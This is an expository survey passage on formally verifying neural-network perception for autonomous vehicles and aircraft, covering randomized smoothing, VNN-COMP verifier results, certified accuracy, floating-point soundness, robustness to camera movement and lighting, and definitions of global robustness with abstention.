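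Verification is hard because a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one sets each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes a unit that computes ReLU(B − A − C), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Extra units can rule out values between 0 and 1, because a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when the input a is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether all these quantities can be zero together can therefore solve the puzzle.

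In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), four tools solved all 100 networks built on this principle from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular image will take to check, though it does mean that no tool can be fast on every network unless P = NP.

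### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's layers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter described the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It builds a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, from the original network. To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the original network on them, and returns the most frequent label.

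Suppose that the top label has a probability of at least q at x, where q is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, σ = 0.25 and q = 0.9 give R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

The formula holds because moving from x to a nearby image x′ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The images that get the top label could form a region of any shape, but among regions with probability q, the one that loses the most probability under the shift is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length r, even that region has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − r/σ), which is above one half when r is less than R.

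The certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%, because q is estimated from a sample of perhaps 100,000 noisy copies. With that confidence and sample size, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. When the output is a distance rather than a label, the median of the noisy estimates can replace the vote. The median at any image within r of x lies between two percentiles of the estimates at x, roughly the 34th and 66th when σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1.

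The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, so a vehicle that runs the trained network p once on each frame gets no protection from it. If each vote used 1,000 copies, a braking controller that issues 20 commands a second would need 20,000 network runs a second to use the smoothed classifier. A vote with so few copies can also occasionally give the wrong label.

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it to certify 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at an L2 distance of 0.5. This radius is tiny in L∞ terms. A 224×224 ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, and if all of them change by the same amount, each can change by only about a third of a grey level. The certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels, up to half of the full brightness range for a single colour value.

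### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on common problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 refutations. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

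Many of these problems involve small networks or have nothing to do with images. The results on image networks vary much more:

| Network and input | Best result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|
| VGG16, photographs of 224×224 pixels | 18 of 18 proved |
| Simplified YOLOv2 detector, 52×52 pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Two residual networks, 32×32 pixels, 100 classes | 127 proved and 33 refuted, of 200 |
| Two small vision transformers, 32×32 pixels | 123 of 200 proved |
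| Three traffic-sign networks, up to 64×64 pixels | none proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |

Tools have solved verification problems on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out verification. But some of the 18 VGG16 problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive. These results don't mean that tools can verify VGG16 against noise in every pixel of an arbitrary photograph.

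The detector's developers replaced most of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network to make verification feasible. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with sufficient confidence. It applies to the network's raw outputs, so the proof does not cover the later step of discarding overlapping boxes. The largest input in the competition, with about 1.2 million values, belonged to an aerospace benchmark of six problems. Several tools refuted all six, so that benchmark gives no evidence that proofs are possible for inputs of that size.

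Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compare them, which involves multiplications and exponentials that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The two vision transformers in the competition have at most 76,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million in the standard ViT-Base model, and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The perturbation is a single grey level, ε = 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which developed this benchmark, removed the images that simple bounds could verify, so all 123 proofs are for harder cases.

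Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark can't confirm this, because its developers had also removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. A faulty verifier that always returned "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed. The judges penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks, which is a further reason for caution.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, as the traffic-sign networks show. Two of the three recognise more than 95% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems. The networks' weights or activations take only the values +1 and −1, which suits small onboard computers.

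### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise a network's local robustness by its certified accuracy: the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the correct label has the highest score throughout the ball. For networks analysed by bounds rather than by noise, these are among the best current results in L∞:

| Images | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
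|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains photographs of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) treats a gap between scores as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 percentage points, because retraining the same network can change the result by that much. By this threshold, Melis and colleagues' own 28.19% on TinyImageNet is not significantly different from the figure in the table.

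These scores depend on training networks to be easy to verify. Certified training calculates interval bounds for each training image and penalises the network if the bounds allow a wrong label. Intervals are looser than linear bounds, but Melis and colleagues note that training with intervals works better, possibly because tighter bounds make the optimisation harder. Recent methods mix this penalty with ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from images produced by an attack.

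Robustness is much harder to prove for a network trained without the interval penalty. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images alone, and at ε = 2/255 a strong set of attacks failed on 72.41% of the test images. But the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A second network, trained with the interval penalty, was provably robust at 65.08% of the images and withstood the attacks at 68.39%, so its true robustness lies between those figures. Its ordinary accuracy was 79.21%, compared with 88.67% for the first network.

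The 40.39% at ε = 8/255 comes from SortNet, whose architecture prevents any score from changing by more than the largest pixel change. A margin above 2ε at x therefore proves robustness without a search.

Undecided cases can distort comparisons between networks. Ladner and colleagues describe two CIFAR-10 networks that α,β-CROWN checked at ε = 2/255 on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It verified 66.04% of the images for the narrower network and left 6.58% undecided. For the wider network, it verified 60.28% and left 14.33% undecided. The true figure is therefore at most 72.62% for the narrower network and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust. The wider network's timeouts alone used more than 16 days of computing time.

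Verifying the balls around similar images together can save time. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a tool that merges balls that the network processes in similar ways and separates them if the joint proof fails. On digit and CIFAR-10 images, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one.

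### From test images to the next frame

A certified accuracy of 66% is a statistic about the test images, even though the proof for each certified image is exact. If future images come at random from the same source as the 10,000 test images, about 66% of them will also be certifiable, give or take one percentage point, but we can't tell from the figure which ones.

The proofs cover only the balls around the test images, and those balls can be far apart. According to Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in L∞ distance, so no two balls of radius ε = 0.1 touch.

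Even when a high percentage of frames are certifiable, the chance that every frame in a manoeuvre is certifiable can be much lower. A car that brakes fully from 20 metres per second takes about 2.5 seconds to stop, during which the controller uses about 50 frames. If 99% of frames are certifiable, independently of one another, the chance that all 50 are certifiable is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Real frames are not independent, since a puddle or a low sun affects many in a row. This makes an entirely certifiable stop more likely, but it also means that uncertifiable frames tend to occur together.

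In principle, the car could run a verifier on each new frame, which would remove the need to generalise from test images. Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network, so this is conceivable for networks trained to be verified with them. A search with a limit of 1,000 seconds is too slow for a controller that needs an estimate every 50 milliseconds.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

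Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because numbers of that size are spaced 8 apart and the added 1 is rounded away. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Different processors and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

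Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that rounding in a deployed network's arithmetic can invalidate a robustness proof. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested could be misled by such networks. Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this only ensures that their bounds contain the exact real-number output. The deployed network's output can still fall outside those bounds.

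These networks were built to deceive, whereas rounding errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny. Such errors are most likely to invalidate a proof when the proved margin is also tiny. Engineers could require a margin larger than any rounding error the vehicle's processor can produce, but they would first have to bound that error for every order of operations the processor might use. If the vehicle runs a compressed version of the network, for example with 8-bit weights, that version is a different function and needs its own proof.

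Rounding also affects the competition. Previously, one tool could refute a property with an image that violated it only within a small tolerance while another tool proved the same property, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the image has to lie exactly within the ball, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the violation depends on a tolerance of 0.0001 in the output, the tool isn't penalised, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the details of the calculation.

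Verifiers can also contain programming errors. One benchmark in the competition contains hidden counterexamples that common attacks rarely find, to catch tools that claim false proofs. On the benchmark's 60 problems, the judges penalised NeuralSAT for eight answers and α,β-CROWN for one, although a penalty can also mean that a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check the result.

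## Robustness to movement, light and weather

A camera on a moving vehicle produces image changes that a small L∞ ball doesn't contain. Suppose an image is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, and the camera turns enough to move the edge between them by one pixel. Every pixel in one column switches between 0 and 1. The scene is nearly the same, but the L∞ distance between the two images is 1, about 32 times the common radius of 8/255. A ball around the original image would need ε = 1 to contain the shifted one, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

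Changes in light cause the same problem. In *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018) compare two altered versions of a handwritten digit, one brightened and one with random noise. Their L∞ distances from the original are 17.16 and 16.02 respectively, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255. Any L∞ ball around the original that contains the brightened digit therefore contains the noisy one. The brightened digit should clearly keep its label, but they think this is less clear for the noisy one. They conclude that a definition based on distance can't capture robustness to changes in light or position.

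### Transformations with a few parameters

They define robustness over a transformation instead. Let T(x, θ) be the image that results from transforming x with parameters θ, and let Θ be the range of parameters that the network must tolerate. (θ no longer stands for the heading error.) A classifier is robust at x if

for all θ in Θ, p(T(x, θ)) = p(x).

For a regression network, the corresponding condition is |p(T(x, θ)) − p(x)| ≤ δ. A change in light needs only two parameters, a contrast factor μ and a brightness offset ν, which turn each pixel value v into μv + ν. The verifier therefore searches a two-dimensional space, regardless of how many pixels the image has.

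Kouvaros and Lomuscio place the transformation in front of the network as extra layers and encode everything as a mixed-integer linear program. The image x is fixed, so each brightened pixel is a linear function of μ and ν, and the encoding is exact. For shifts, they use one binary variable for each possible whole-pixel shift and require exactly one to be 1. They encode scaling in the same way, averaging blocks of pixels to shrink the image and repeating pixels to enlarge it. The solver then searches for parameters that give a wrong label at least as high a score as the correct one, and the network is robust at x if none exist.

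Real cameras don't move by whole pixels. Encoding the in-between images exactly took too many variables, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio let every pixel vary by up to ρ after the shift. This brings back the ball of perturbations around each image, and sharp edges make that ball large. Moving the black-and-white edge by half a pixel turns a column grey, with a value of 0.5, so ρ has to be 0.5 to cover that image. But every image is within 0.5 of uniform grey, so with that ρ a network can be robust only at images it labels the same way as uniform grey.

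They tested a network with 1,481 units and 93% accuracy on 100 MNIST digits that it classified correctly, with a limit of 200 seconds per digit. For changes in light, the solver decided at least 97 of the 100 cases in every range, but the network was robust for no more than two digits, even when the contrast varied by only 1%. The solver decided only five cases for shifts of up to one pixel and 90 for shifts of up to nine pixels, and the network was not robust in any of the cases it decided. For scaling, the network was robust for at most seven digits.

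Some of these failures come from the specification, although the paper calls the network brittle. The zoom formula, as written, enlarges an image by a factor of 7 by keeping only the 4×4 pixels in its top left corner, which are almost always blank in MNIST. A network gives every blank image the same label, so at most one class of digits, about a tenth of the total, can pass. The counts also look inconsistent. For zoom factors from 2 to 7, two digits were robust and three were undecided, yet seven were robust for factors from 2 to 9. Any digit that is robust over the wider range is also robust over the narrower one, so the digits or the settings must have differed.

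### When the right answer moves with the camera

The definition above requires invariance, meaning that the output stays the same when the image is transformed. Invariance is right for many labels, since a stop sign remains a stop sign when the camera turns by 2 degrees. It is also right for position estimates when only the light changes, because the aircraft has not moved. In the camera map, the environment conditions e have changed but the state s has not.

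Invariance is the wrong requirement when T changes the state. Suppose the taxiing aircraft is 5 metres from the centre line, and T produces the view from a camera 1 metre closer to the line. The correct estimate is now 4 metres. If the network correctly estimated 5 metres before, invariance with δ = 0.5 allows no estimate below 4.5 metres, so it rules out the correct one. A network that met the requirement with δ = 0 for every sideways movement would give the same position everywhere on the runway, and the controller could not use it to steer.

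Position estimates need equivariance, meaning that the output changes by the amount that the true state changes. If Δ(θ) is that amount, the corrected specification is

for all θ in Θ, |p(T(x, θ)) − (p(x) + Δ(θ))| ≤ δ.

Setting Δ(θ) = 0 gives invariance again. Like invariance, this condition doesn't require p(x) itself to be correct. If the true state s at x is known, engineers can require correctness directly:

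for all θ in Θ, |p(T(x, θ)) − (s + Δ(θ))| ≤ r.

In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Liu (2023) recommends a specification for estimating an object's position and orientation. It bounds the estimation error under camera movement and lighting changes, instead of checking robustness to pixel noise around sampled images.

One network may need both properties. If the taxiing aircraft and its camera turn 5 degrees on the spot, the heading estimate should change by 5 degrees and the cross-track estimate should not change. If the camera instead slips 5 degrees in its mount, it takes the same picture but the aircraft's heading has not changed, so any network's heading estimate will be wrong by at least 2.5 degrees in one of the two cases.

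Invariance is a suitable requirement for a robot arm watched by a camera mounted separately from it. If someone knocks the camera, the arm and the objects stay where they were, so the right action stays the same. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) measures how far the arm's commands change when such a camera turns and moves, with each of six position and rotation parameters kept within a set range.

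### Comparing scenes instead of pixels

Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, define closeness between scenes rather than images. A scene description lists what is present, such as cars, pedestrians and the shape of the road, with their properties. A renderer R turns the description into an image, taking the place of the camera map c. With s standing for the whole description, semantic robustness requires that

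for all s and s′, if s is close to s′, then p(R(s)) is close to p(R(s′)).

The two images may differ in every pixel and still be equivalent inputs, which Seshia gives as a reason for the definition. The definition also avoids the conflict over faint obstacles, because engineers can treat a road with a faint vehicle as far from an empty road, however low the contrast.

Someone still has to decide which scenes count as close. Seshia and colleagues don't specify a distance measure because they think scene descriptions and rendering are too poorly understood to choose one. If the renderer is differentiable, an attacker can use gradients to search for scene parameters that cause failures, much as ordinary attacks use gradients to search for pixel changes.

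A scene description s also specifies the correct output for the image rendered from it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues use this to write specifications of the form "for all s, the output p(R(s)) satisfies Φ for s", where Φ can require, for example, that the network detect every pedestrian listed in s. Nobody could write this correctness condition directly over pixels. The guarantee applies to every image that the simulator can generate, including images outside the training set, but not to images that the simulator cannot generate.

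### Putting a learned renderer before the network

A simulator is usually too complicated for a proof tool. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, train a small neural network, the decoder, to imitate one. Their perception network estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. The decoder G takes the distance d and the car's yaw angle ψ and produces a black-and-white picture of 16×16 pixels. They connect the two networks and ask the verifier whether

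for all d and ψ in the range, |p(G(d, ψ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

This specification compares each estimate with the true distance, so the required estimate changes as the car moves. The verifier searches two parameters, distance and angle, instead of 256 pixels. Engineers can therefore see from a counterexample the distance and angle at which the network fails.

The verification used a decoder trained on 10,000 simulated images and covered distances from 0.37 to 3 metres to the left of the line and angles from −0.03 to 0.17 radians, divided into 400 cells. The tool proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and reached no answer in 126. This took 208 hours, although the perception network had only one hidden layer of 64 units. The failures were concentrated close to the line at negative angles and about 3 metres from it at positive angles.

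A second experiment used training images with gaps of varying width cut into the line. The decoder received an extra input z, which came to control the gap through training, without anyone assigning it that role. With a tolerance of 0.5 metres, the tool proved the property for 89 of 242 cells, refuted it for 88 and left 65 undecided.

Serrano and colleagues describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder", since the proof for a cell covers every image the decoder generates there. The decoder's images had an average similarity score of 0.823 when compared with the simulator's, where 1 means identical. This average doesn't bound the difference for any particular image, so the proof doesn't apply to the simulator, let alone to a real road.

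### Recognising the relevant images inside the network

Engineers can also describe a set of images by a property they share, without generating any. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined an Audi network that takes camera images and proposes the next waypoint and orientation for a car. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. "Bends right" has no practical definition in terms of pixels, so people labelled example images and the researchers trained a small classifier, called the characterizer, to recognise the property. The characterizer takes as input the values in a layer near the network's output, rather than the image itself.

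The verifier then ignores the earlier layers and searches for values in that layer that make the characterizer report a right bend and the remaining layers steer far left. Allowing every possible value would produce false alarms, so the researchers restricted the search to the ranges of values, and of differences between neighbouring units, that occurred in training images from a section of the German A9 motorway. The proof applies only within these ranges, so the car must monitor the values and differences while driving and raise a warning if any fall outside them.

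Under these conditions, they proved that the network never steers far left on a right bend, but could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead on one. They suspected that the network itself was the reason. Some characterizers failed altogether. The one for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that wasn't needed to compute the output.

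The proof also depends on the characterizer detecting every right bend. If it misses right bends in a fraction γ of all images, Cheng and colleagues can claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. The missed images may well include the dangerous ones. If the early layers output the values of a left bend for an image of a right bend, the characterizer detects no right bend, and the proof excludes the image on which the car steers the wrong way.

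### Certificates for camera movement

The most direct recent results come from Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. When a camera moves in front of a flat surface, such as a traffic sign, geometry gives an exact formula, called a homography, for where each point of the old picture appears in the new one. Each pixel value is then a known function of the camera's movement. The method encloses this function between straight-line pieces, using a limit on how fast it can change to ensure that the lines never cross it. A verifier then checks whether the label stays the same. These are the shares of images that it certified, from 100 per dataset:

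| Camera movement | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The share of images certified falls quickly as the movement grows. For yaw on MNIST, the method certified 76% of the digits at 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10 degrees. Another test used a classifier that its developers had trained, without any robustness objective, to indicate to a pilot whether the runway is visible. The method could certify only 16% of its test images for movements of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

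The verifier can fail to certify an image even when the network is robust on it. It timed out 178 times on the traffic signs, and the straight-line bounds include some images that no camera movement could produce. At a distance of one kilometre, moving the camera 10 centimetres changes the viewing angle by only about 0.006 degrees. It is therefore unclear how much of the runway result is due to a fragile network and how much to loose bounds.

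A restriction to flat surfaces excludes most of a road scene. The 2026 verification competition used images of furnished rooms, with 32×56 pixels and 20 labels, generated from a dense cloud of measured points. Ladner and colleagues give 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the camera movements. Each pixel may take any value between its lowest and highest during the movement, independently of the others. Even such a tiny movement therefore becomes a box in pixel space, which again includes pictures the camera could never take.

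The newest work on aircraft position searches for failures but does not prove that none exist. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) study a system in which a neural network finds the four corners of the runway and a geometric solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. They roll the image by up to 30 degrees, the most that airliners normally bank, and vary its contrast. The corners must move with the image, but the calculated position must stay the same because rolling doesn't move the aircraft. Their specification compares the calculated position with the true one and allows an error of 1,000 metres, which is generous for a landing and about five times the median error of 201 metres on unaltered images.

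The search divides the range of angles and contrasts into boxes and concentrates on those that could still contain the largest error. It found errors above 1,000 metres and ruled out more than 80% of the range within ten rounds. A gradient-based attack did worse than random sampling, so a failed gradient attack is especially weak evidence of robustness here. The search is guaranteed to approach the worst case eventually only if the error changes smoothly, and it does not when the network switches to a different candidate runway.

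Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, estimate a camera's pose (its position and angle) without a trained network. For a target of known shape, such as standard runway markings, they cover all possible poses with small boxes. For each box, they calculate in advance an image that encloses everything the camera could see of the target from any pose in that box. When a real image arrives, they discard every box that could not have produced it and narrow down the rest. The remaining set is certain to contain the true pose, provided that the target's shape and the camera model are right, the noise stays within a set limit, and no pixels along the target's edges are missing.

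### One scene and a few parameters

Each added parameter multiplies the number of cells to verify. With 20 divisions per parameter, as in the lane-marking experiment, two parameters give 400 cells, and the six parameters of a full camera pose give 64 million. At that experiment's average of about half an hour per cell, verifying them all would take about 3,800 years. A verifier that splits cells only where necessary would need far fewer, but light and weather add more parameters.

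Weather is the least developed of the three. Theau and Ducoffe use contrast to represent clouds and sun glare, but contrast changes every pixel by the same rule, whereas a low sun causes glare in one part of the image and shadows in another. Durand and colleagues mention snow and lens flare as more complex changes than camera movement. Proving robustness to either would require a formula for how it changes the image, and an error in that formula could invalidate the proof without the verifier detecting it.

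Even a simple turn of the camera brings things into view that the original photograph doesn't contain, so simulating the turn means making up the missing pixels. Durand and colleagues normally make them black. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 34% of the images this way, and 42% when they mirrored the edge of the picture instead. Neither method shows what was really there, which could be a pedestrian.

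Most of these certificates also start from one photograph. Liu distinguishes robustness at sampled pictures of pandas from robustness for all pictures of pandas. Kouvaros and Lomuscio mention a global version of their property, independent of any particular image, but don't define it because their method can't check it.

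## What global robustness demands over all images

Global robustness does not depend on a chosen image. For a network that estimates a number, such as the cross-track error, it requires that

for all x and x′ in X, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then |p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ δ.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues gave an early version of this definition, in which x and x′ range over a region D that the engineer chooses. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition, where the region is a box with a lowest and a highest value for each input. They argue that control systems need the global property because a controller such as adaptive cruise control should respond consistently to similar surroundings across a wide range of situations.

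The main argument for global robustness is that engineers can prove it before the vehicle moves, and the proof covers every future camera frame. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) points out that nobody knows in advance which inputs a running system will receive, and that checking local robustness at each one as it arrives is usually too slow.

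The two-pixel network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), used above to illustrate local checks, is simple enough to prove globally robust by hand. Pixel values are never negative, so f always equals the larger of 2·x1 and x1 + x2. If each pixel changes by at most 0.1, each of these quantities changes by at most 0.2, and so does the larger of them. The network is therefore globally robust with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2. No smaller δ works for this ε, because f is 1.0 at (0.5, 0.5) and 1.2 at (0.6, 0.5).

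### A violation takes two runs

Suppose TinyTaxiNet estimates 2 metres at a test image x, and δ is 0.5 metres. If it estimates 3 metres at some other image in the ball around x, that single run refutes local robustness at x. An estimate of 3 metres cannot by itself refute global robustness, because the network may give any estimate to an image as long as it gives similar estimates to all nearby images. A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of close images whose estimates differ by more than δ.

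*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) attributes this difference to the fixed image in the local property, whose known output can be used for comparison. Computer scientists call global robustness a two-safety property because showing a violation takes two runs. Monotonicity, which the wildfire study verified, is also a two-safety property, since an output can be too low only relative to another output.

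An ordinary verifier handles one run at a time, so Boetius and Leue build a larger network that contains two copies of p. Its inputs are an image x and a list of changes t, each between −ε and ε. It adds t to x, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 to get x′, runs one copy of p on each image, and outputs

δ − |p(x) − p(x′)|.

Global robustness holds exactly when this output is never negative. For TinyTaxiNet, the larger network has twice as many ReLUs and 256 inputs instead of 128, and the verifier has to search the whole image space.

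### Local proofs and Lipschitz bounds

A regression network is globally robust exactly when it is locally robust at every image in X, with the same ε and δ. Local robustness at every test image is a much weaker condition. Within the ball around a test image, it only limits how much each image's estimate can differ from the test image's estimate, so the estimates for two nearly identical images in the ball can differ by up to 2δ. It doesn't limit the estimates for images outside these balls.

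As in the local case, a Lipschitz bound over the whole image space is stronger than global robustness because it rules out sudden jumps in the output between almost identical images, which global robustness allows if they are no larger than δ.

For images far apart, the two properties are nearly equivalent. Let d be the distance between x and x′. One can go from x to x′ in a straight line with at most d/ε + 1 steps of length ε or less, and the output changes by at most δ at each step. Therefore

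|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ (δ/ε)·d + δ,

which is a Lipschitz bound with L = δ/ε and an allowance of δ for jumps.

### Why the plain classifier version fails

For a classifier, the obvious definition is that any two images within ε of each other get the same label:

for all x and x′ in X, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then p(x) = p(x′).

Only a constant classifier can satisfy this. Suppose that a classifier labels image a "vehicle" and image b "no object". Choose a whole number n at least as large as ‖b − a‖/ε, and define the images

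z_k = a + (k/n)·(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, n.

The sequence starts at a and ends at b. Every pixel of z_k lies between the corresponding pixels of a and b, so z_k belongs to X. Neighbouring images are ‖b − a‖/n apart, which is at most ε. Since a and b have different labels, at least one pair of neighbours must also have different labels, which violates the property.

The proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works or how accurate it is. It also gives a quick way to find the violation. With ε = 8/255 in L∞, 32 steps are always enough to get from one image to the other. An engineer can run the classifier on the middle image, keep the half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. After five runs, only one step remains, and its two ends form a counterexample.

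Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, 2024) and Athavale and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering the boundary between two classes, where arbitrarily close images get different labels.

The images in the middle of the sequence are double exposures that no camera would normally record, but the same failure can occur in real footage of a vehicle slowly emerging from fog. The first frame shows an empty road, the last shows a vehicle, and at a high enough frame rate each frame differs very little from the one before. A classifier that is right about the first and last frames must change its answer somewhere in between.

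Guy Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting only how much each label's score can change between close images, as in their local version, so the top label can still change. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that changes in the top label are exactly what users of a classifier care about. The alternatives still require the label to stay the same between close images, but exempt some images.

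### Allowing the network to abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, which means the network declines to classify the image. Its definition requires that any two images within ε of each other get the same label, or that at least one gets ⊥. On any path between two classes, the network must therefore output ⊥ over a stretch at least ε long.

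A classifier can meet this requirement by giving its usual label only where it is provably locally robust with radius ε/2, and ⊥ everywhere else. Two images within ε of each other then can't get different labels, because the image halfway between them would have to get both. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) gives a similar method for any type of classifier, keeping the label where the classifier is stable and abstaining elsewhere.

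Leino and colleagues make the local check fast by using Lipschitz bounds. Let y_i be the score of label i and K_i an upper limit on how fast that score can change with the image. Within a distance ε, the score of the leading label j can fall by at most K_j·ε, and another score can rise by at most K_i·ε. The network therefore answers j only if

y_j > y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε for every other label i.

For example, if every K is 20 and ε is 0.05, the leading label must lead by more than 2. Meeting this margin certifies local robustness with radius ε, so the network is globally robust at distance 2ε. On MNIST digits, their network gave a correct and certified answer for 63% of test images at an L2 radius of 1.58. It misclassified the others or declined to certify them.

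The certificate depends on the program that calculates the limits K. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that an attacker could exploit earlier implementations to obtain false certificates in some circumstances. Many of these implementations estimate the limits by power iteration, which improves an approximation step by step and can stop below the true value. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved it correct.

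A classifier that always abstains satisfies the definition. Leino and colleagues hope that training will confine ⊥ to images unlike the real data, but this can't always work. In the example of the vehicle in the fog, all the frames are real, but if they change in small enough steps, a globally robust classifier has to abstain on some of them.

The car must still act when the network abstains. If the controller brakes for both "vehicle" and ⊥, the choice between braking and not braking is a classifier with two labels. This classifier isn't constant, so by the same proof there are two close images for which the car acts differently. Abstaining lets engineers move this abrupt change to images where the worst outcome is unnecessary braking, but it doesn't remove the change.

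### Exempting images with low confidence

Another approach uses the network's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its top label. The definition from *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies only when the confidence at one of the two images is above a threshold τ:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then p(x) = p(x′).

This definition requires the network to be locally robust at every image it classifies confidently. Images near class boundaries usually have low confidence, so a useful network can satisfy this requirement. Athavale and colleagues later found the definition too strict because it also forbids a change from a confident label to a different, low-confidence one. In their example, changing a few pixels turns a dog at 95% confidence into a cat at 60%. A system that rejects every answer below 80% confidence would never act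 on the cat label. Their symmetric version, published in 2026, requires the labels to match only if the confidence is above τ at both images.

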